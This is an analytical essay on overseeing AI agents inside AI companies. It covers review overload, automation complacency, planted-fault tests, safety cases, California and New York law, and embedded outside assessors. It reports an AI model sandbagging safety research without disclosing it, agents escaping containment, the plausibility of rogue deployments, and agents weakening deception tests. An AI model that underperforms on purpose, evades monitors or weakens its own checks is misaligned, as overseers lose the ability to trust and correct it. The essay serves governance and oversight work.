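Some evidence suggests that review can cope with a large increase in work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company was a favourable place to try this because it paid for AI tools and did not limit their use.

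By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the pull requests were larger. But the share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. In the two weeks after adding AI-written code, developers opened bug fixes no more often than new features.

He and colleagues can confidently attribute only part of the doubling to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of other developers at the company in the same months, and found that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so they couldn't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company.

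The company also had more developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The table below converts the study's percentages into rough numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
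| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the total number of pull requests grew faster, and about nine times as many went through without any human review. Automated review made up for much of the shortfall, rising from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by bypassing its human reviewers, who hadn't become any faster.

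Supporters of formal controls can reasonably welcome this, because the company replaced a lot of human review with an automated check and the most obvious sign of trouble didn't get worse. Many of the earlier human reviews may have found little.

But reverts are a limited measure of quality. People revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change, and find it easier to undo than to repair. If weaker review lets through a fault that nobody notices, the revert rate stays the same. He and colleagues say that reverts and quick fixes don't measure defects, incidents or how easy the code will be to maintain. They take their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but can't rule out some loss of quality.

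The missing faults could be especially important in an AI company. Somebody will complain within minutes if an agent breaks a customer's login page. But if an agent slightly weakens a test for detecting deception, every model will do a little better on the test, and nobody will want to revert the change.

### Why people stop looking

The study also can't show why reviewers approved so many pull requests without comment. They may have read the code, found it good and had nothing to add, or they may have barely read it. Research on automation gives some reason to worry about the second possibility.

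In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a task because people are unreliable at it, and then ask people to watch the automation for mistakes. Even a motivated person struggles to watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators who rarely do the work themselves also lose the skills they would need if the automation failed. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise an automated process often still have skills from doing it by hand, but their successors will not have them.

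AI companies are at that early stage. Today's researchers learned to debug experiments by doing it for years. Someone who joins a company in 2028 may have watched agents debug experiments without doing much of it alone, but might still have to approve the agents' work.

Bainbridge also saw that when a computer makes decisions faster or from more information than a person can handle, the person can't check each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That may be enough for a chemical plant with a few well-understood measurements, but it is less reassuring for research, where a result can look acceptable and still be wrong.

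Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found that people are most likely to monitor automation badly when other work competes for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. In a related problem they call automation bias, people follow wrong automated recommendations or miss problems because the system didn't point them out. Working in a team doesn't reliably prevent this.

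In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept switching between high and low. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, they missed very little.

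The experiment suggests that an AI company should use some reviewers who have no research of their own to finish, and should plant occasional faults so that reviewers expect to find some. Neither measure is a complete solution, because the participants only had to notice simple failures on a gauge, while a reviewer of AI research also has to understand the work.

The data from He and colleagues only partly fit the complacency research. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those written with AI got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. So reviewers weren't approving code simply because AI had written it. More likely, they had too much code of all kinds to review.

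### Easy-to-check work and work that needs judgment

The outlook is less discouraging because some research is much easier to check than the rest, and AI has made most of its measured progress there. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where software can verify an answer. Companies can train models on such tasks by automatically rewarding correct answers, and can later use the same checks to supervise the models' work. The fastest-growing part of AI research may therefore also be the easiest to oversee.

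Even alignment research includes work of this kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on reducing ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

The agents proposed training methods and data, and were judged on whether these reduced a failure without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not worked on, to longer test conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

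The agents' best methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the researchers, who each had at most eight hours and one attempt at a method. It is still a strong result, especially since giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't help.

The agents could do so well partly because people had already done some of the hardest work. Someone had decided what counts as deception, built a benchmark for it and persuaded others that it measures the right thing. An overseer can then check a thousand proposed methods by running the benchmark on each, and use a second, hidden benchmark to catch methods that merely exploit the first.

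Decisions about which research is worth doing are harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs labelled by experts. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time. Random guessing would score 50%, and the researchers estimated that a human expert would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the best model's score is barely distinguishable from chance.

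If human experts agree with the labels on only about three pairs in four, a company can't settle a doubtful case by asking one expert.

Weak proposals can also look good. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by six AI models with papers that researchers later published in the same four fields. In a blinded review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, but the gap was smallest for presentation and largest for how likely the idea was to succeed. A busy reviewer who judges proposals by how clear and professional they look would therefore be relying on one of the least useful signs of quality.

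METR reported in its November update that it had asked models to design new tests of AI capabilities and had its own staff score them. The staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company that had its models design the tests for their successors would have little reason to trust the results.

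Easy and hard tasks don't divide neatly between engineering and research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models. When a task has a clear test, frequent failure is mostly a nuisance, because the company finds out. A 21% failure rate at watching training runs could be more serious if staff have stopped watching the runs themselves.

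Mistakes in work that needs judgment could build up even if no model is trying to cause harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a company that uses each generation of agents to work out how to align the next. The paper is about the risk that, without any sabotage, the agents produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, but the argument contains a serious error that neither people nor other agents spot. The company would then go ahead with more confidence than it had before the research, whereas if the agents had failed to find a solution, it would at least know they had failed.

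Such errors would be harder to find if a model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research than on matched capabilities research, without disclosing this.

### Where staged delegation should hold, and where it should fail first

Staged delegation should hold up best for tasks that have a clear, automatic test and can cause only limited losses. If an agent's task is to make a program faster without changing its output, the company can run the same tests on 10,000 attempts as on 10, using more computing power but hardly any more reviewers. People still have to maintain the tests and occasionally check whether agents have found a way to pass them without doing the job. On the ladder described earlier, most of this work belongs at tiers 2 and 3, where agents edit isolated copies and run small experiments.

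Delegation will probably fail first where a person's approval is the main safeguard and a bad result looks much like a good one. At tier 4, a second person approves each change to shared systems. That works for five changes a day but may become a formality at 100. Changes to safety tests, monitoring and the interpretation of alignment experiments are the most worrying, because an error there can hide other errors. I expect people to keep approving such work long after they stop understanding it, because they need a reason only when they refuse.

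A company could learn more about this failure by tracking the share of planted faults that reviewers catch for each kind of task than by tracking completed tasks or the revert rate, neither of which will reveal it. Suppose agent labour quadruples over six months. Reviewers catch 90 of 100 planted faults in tested code at the start and 89 at the end, but in experiment reports the number falls from 70 to 45. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. The company could keep expanding the coding work, but it would have evidence that oversight of the reports had fallen behind.

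Planted faults are harder to design for work that needs judgment, because experts may disagree about what counts as a fault. The company can instead have two people review the same work separately. If one finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and they have *c* in common, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ (*a* × *b*) ÷ *c*

If the first reviewer finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. This assumes that the reviewers' chances of finding each fault are unrelated. If some faults are too subtle for either of them, the real total is higher, so the company should treat the estimate as a minimum.

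It should also record how each real fault was found and how long that took. If reviewers used to find most faults within two days, and staff now find most only when something breaks weeks later, review is failing even if the total number of faults hasn't changed. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside the targets for output. They also want companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer examine.

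These measurements describe the reviewers and their tools, so, unlike the old model's record, much of what the company learns from them stays useful when it replaces the model. The company could also use them to limit how many agents it assigns. For example, it could require reviewers to catch at least 80% of planted faults in a given kind of work before assigning more agents to that work. If the share fell below 80%, the company would reduce the number of agents until reviewers met the threshold again, even if the agents had done nothing wrong.

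## Who can verify a company's controls from outside

If a company's reviewers caught only 45 of 100 planted faults, it would have good reason to assign fewer agents. But doing so would reduce its research output, and outsiders might not know the result. The company's own assurance that its controls work is therefore weak evidence, even if nobody there lies, because the people giving it have reasons to interpret doubtful results favourably.

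Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a company's controls work. To invent some more numbers, the company will say they work 99% of the time if they do and 80% of the time if they don't. After hearing the company say so, the outsider should put the chance at

(0.7 × 0.99) ÷ (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 74%

If outsiders are about 70% confident that a company's controls work, approval from an independent assessor who approves 90% of working controls and 20% of failing ones would raise their confidence to 91%. Without such an assessor, formal controls may reduce how much the company has to trust its model, but outsiders still have to trust the company.

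### What the law requires for internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the most detailed duties already in force. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

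Every three months, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The office doesn't get the underlying evidence, and SB 53 gives it no power to inspect the company. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors but don't have to pass an outside audit. The public can't see the summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Developers must publish a risk report only when they make a model available to others, so a model can work inside the company for months without one.

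Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so a break-in like OpenAI's in July, which injured nobody, would probably count only if the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. In the earlier invented example, stopping work for a day cost $5 million, so the largest fine for one violation would cost less than five hours of stopped work. But a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A researcher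 who only works with the agents has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference between the two laws may be the regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, so New York could ask for more detail without passing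 another law.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and its timetable allowed the European Commission to start fining them in August 2026. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, the code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all require plans for managing risks from internal use and reports on the safeguards and remaining risks. However, the AI Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and recital 97 makes an exception for some purely internal uses. A model that a company used only for its own research might therefore fall outside the Act until release.

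Maheshwari and colleagues point out that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They want companies to write a new risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would suit staged delegation better than a report every three months.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and it shows how much discretion those rules leave companies. The framework covers models released to outsiders, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight. OpenAI calls its three tiers for loss of control exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. Outsiders can learn from the framework which kinds of capability worry OpenAI, but not which internal agents can edit shared code today.

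### METR's voluntary review

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, tested how much outsiders can learn if companies cooperate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. The report covered mid-February to mid-March 2026 and examined the companies rather than any particular model release.

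METR asked whether internal AI agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It considered means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether safeguards would let them succeed). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against attempts to find it and shut it down.

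This is a more useful finding than any of the four companies could have provided alone. It concerns internal use, draws on evidence the public can't see, and is unflattering enough to be believable. The companies couldn't veto the report, but they could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with the companies and that this affected its choices.

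A company could also leave the review unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. Suppose ten companies join such a review and five have weak controls. If four of those five leave quietly, the report covers six companies, only one of which has weak controls. Readers would think that one company in six has weak controls, when half of the original group does. There is no sign that this happened in METR's pilot, but a reader couldn't tell if it had. Publishing the list of participants at the start would reveal any departures and take little effort, though fewer companies might then agree to join.

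### Evaluators inside the company

An outside review also depends on what the company thinks to hand over. Apollo Research, a non-governmental group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, therefore proposes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have used earlier versions for months. Testing the model also can't show whether the company's monitoring covers all of its agents or how staff respond to alerts. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problems behind the July attack.

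After Anthropic promised to admit evaluators with this kind of access, Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four assessors on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
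| Transluce | How good OpenAI's internal alignment tests are | A report on released models only |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, although its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The terms of Apollo Research's work at OpenAI give it some freedom to report publicly, but with restrictions. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and can publicly explain the limits of their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something important it learns from an employee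 only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project beginning in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but may not publish results about it. This is the pilot's most serious restriction for readers who want to know about internal use, because it hides the findings that matter most. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report, so someone outside management will at least read it.

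Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the July attack before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilot but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

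Internal messages would be particularly useful for judging whether a company can revoke permissions in practice. A policy document can show who is allowed to stop a run, but messages sent during an alert would show whether that person hesitated and who, if anyone, tried to talk them out of stopping it.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Assessors who work closely with a company can become dependent on it. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a warning that this can happen even to a regulator with the legal power to refuse approval.

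Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do many of the certification checks on its behalf. This was reasonable, because they knew the aircraft best and the FAA didn't have enough staff to check everything.

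During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. A US House committee report from the same year cites an internal 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did checks for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

The FAA approved Boeing's system partly on the basis of an earlier, safer version. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake, because it changes its models and safeguards far more often than Boeing changed its software. An agent that an assessor approves in March may be quite different by May. Assessors therefore need to be told about every important change and to choose some of what they examine themselves.

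Embedded assessors are more independent than Boeing's checkers in that they work for other organizations. But an organization that hopes for another invitation, or for a deal, also has something to lose. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. And no assessor in OpenAI's pilot can stop the company from using a model, whereas the FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX.

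### A safety case for a permission tier

Outsiders can check a company's decision more easily if the company writes down what the decision depends on. A safety case records this, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties it to a given context. The context matters for delegation because evidence that an agent is safe in an isolated copy of some code is not evidence that it is safe in the original.

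OpenAI's September guidelines apply this approach to training runs. 卜 reports that the documentation should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, with tamper-proof records of what agents did. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the argument is valid. The company should have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its conclusions and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

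A company could write the same kind of argument for a permission tier. The table applies it to the hypothetical model from earlier. The company wants to let this model change shared code that staff can restore for $107,000 or less.

| Claim | Evidence | When the claim lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes will cost less than the work is worth | 2,000 similar tasks with no known failure; checkers caught 80% of planted faults | A new model version or kind of task |
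| Safeguards would stop deliberate harm | They stopped all of 300 staged attempts | Wider access or changed safeguards |
| Staff can stop the agent in time | 30 successful rehearsals, some of them unannounced | A failed stop |
| Reviewers can keep up | They still catch at least 80% of planted faults | The share falls below 80% |

If any claim lapses, the agent moves down a tier. An assessor can ask for the records of the 300 staged attempts, repeat some of them, and check that the company tested the same safeguards she is examining. She can do this without judging whether the company is responsible in general.

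A safety case can still be wrong, because the company chooses the claims and may leave out the one that would have failed. The second row, for instance, does not cover attacks that nobody thought to stage. The dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines addresses this problem, and would be more convincing if an outsider wrote it.

### Making safety promises enforceable

A published safety case is also a promise, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has some power to act if a company breaks it, because consumer law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that it monitors all of its agents when it monitors only half, the FTC might treat the statement as deceptive under existing law.

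The FTC has held companies to their promises about privacy. In 2012 it ordered Facebook to stop misrepresenting how it protected users' information. It later accused the company of breaking that order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept closer checks by an independent assessor. The FTC can also demand documents and testimony, so an inquiry into an AI company could uncover evidence that the company would not publish. But the Facebook penalty came seven years after the order, and consumer law may not cover a promise that concerns only internal research.

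Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise to take alerts seriously is much harder to break than a promise to "pause within 30 minutes." SB 53 has the same weakness, because it penalizes developers for breaking frameworks they write themselves. Regulators therefore need to require some specific statements as well as punish false ones.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

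Cost is the weakest objection for a large company. Apollo's pilot took six assessors four months. At a generous $50,000 a month each, that comes to $1.2 million, or about the cost of six hours of stopped work in the earlier example. Staff time and computing power would add to the bill, but not enough to matter to a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The shortage of qualified assessors is a more serious limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the field as still young and says outside assessments can complement a company's internal checks but not replace them. Apollo Research argues that outside groups can make better use of scarce expertise by applying it at several companies.

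A better objection is that an assessor with deep access could leak details that help a competitor or an attacker trying to get past the safeguards. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that assessors also need to keep some test questions from the developer so that the results stay meaningful. Apollo suggests that an assessor can study the sensitive material and publish only the conclusion. The public then has to trust the assessor's judgment, but that is still better than trusting the company's if the assessor has less to gain from a favourable answer.

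This objection justifies hiding how a monitor works, but not how much of the agents' work it covers or how long staff took to respond to its last ten serious alerts.

Delay matters most when companies replace models quickly. METR's report came out about two months after the period it covered, by which time the invented company would have replaced its model. If every model had to wait four months for an assessment, companies would either adopt new models late or ignore the assessors. It makes more sense to assess the company's controls and staff regularly and let new models start at a low tier in the meantime. A model would have to wait for an outside assessment only before moving to a tier where the possible loss is very large.

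Companies also want time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include this. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole, as long as there is a deadline. Without one, the company could hold back an embarrassing finding by fixing the problem slowly.

### The minimum an outsider needs

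Most current disclosures describe policies or individual incidents. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, for example, came with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports are valuable, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a company delegates work to its AI systems in stages or can revoke that delegation. Four further disclosures would make that possible.

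| What the company discloses | What an outsider can judge |
|---|---|
| The permission tiers, and the date each internal model entered each one | Whether access widens in steps or all at once |
| The evidence behind each promotion | Whether the evidence came before the access and fits the possible loss |
| The share of agents' work under monitoring, and the number of exemptions | Whether the tiers describe what agents really do |
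| Each demotion or stop, with the times of the alert, the order and the confirmed end of the work | Whether the company withdraws permissions in time |

The company could publish the dates, counts and times, with code names for unreleased models, and show the detailed evidence only to assessors and regulators. Most of this information should already exist if the company runs its tiers properly, so failing to produce the list of exemptions within a few days would be some evidence that it doesn't.

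The times in the last row need to cover the whole response, but OpenAI's 35-second figure is measured only from when someone gives the order. 日本時事新聞 reports that work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, but that describes how the system should work. The September escape, when the automatic shutdown failed, is better evidence of how readily the permission could be revoked.

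A company that reports forty promotions in a year and no demotions deserves some suspicion. Its agents may have behaved perfectly, but more likely the company rarely demotes agents that misbehave. To find out, an assessor could pick 60 serious alerts at random and trace each one through the original records. If staff handled all 60 properly, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 5% on the share of serious alerts they mishandle. The assessor has to choose the alerts, because a company could probably find 60 that it handled well even if it mishandled half of all its alerts.
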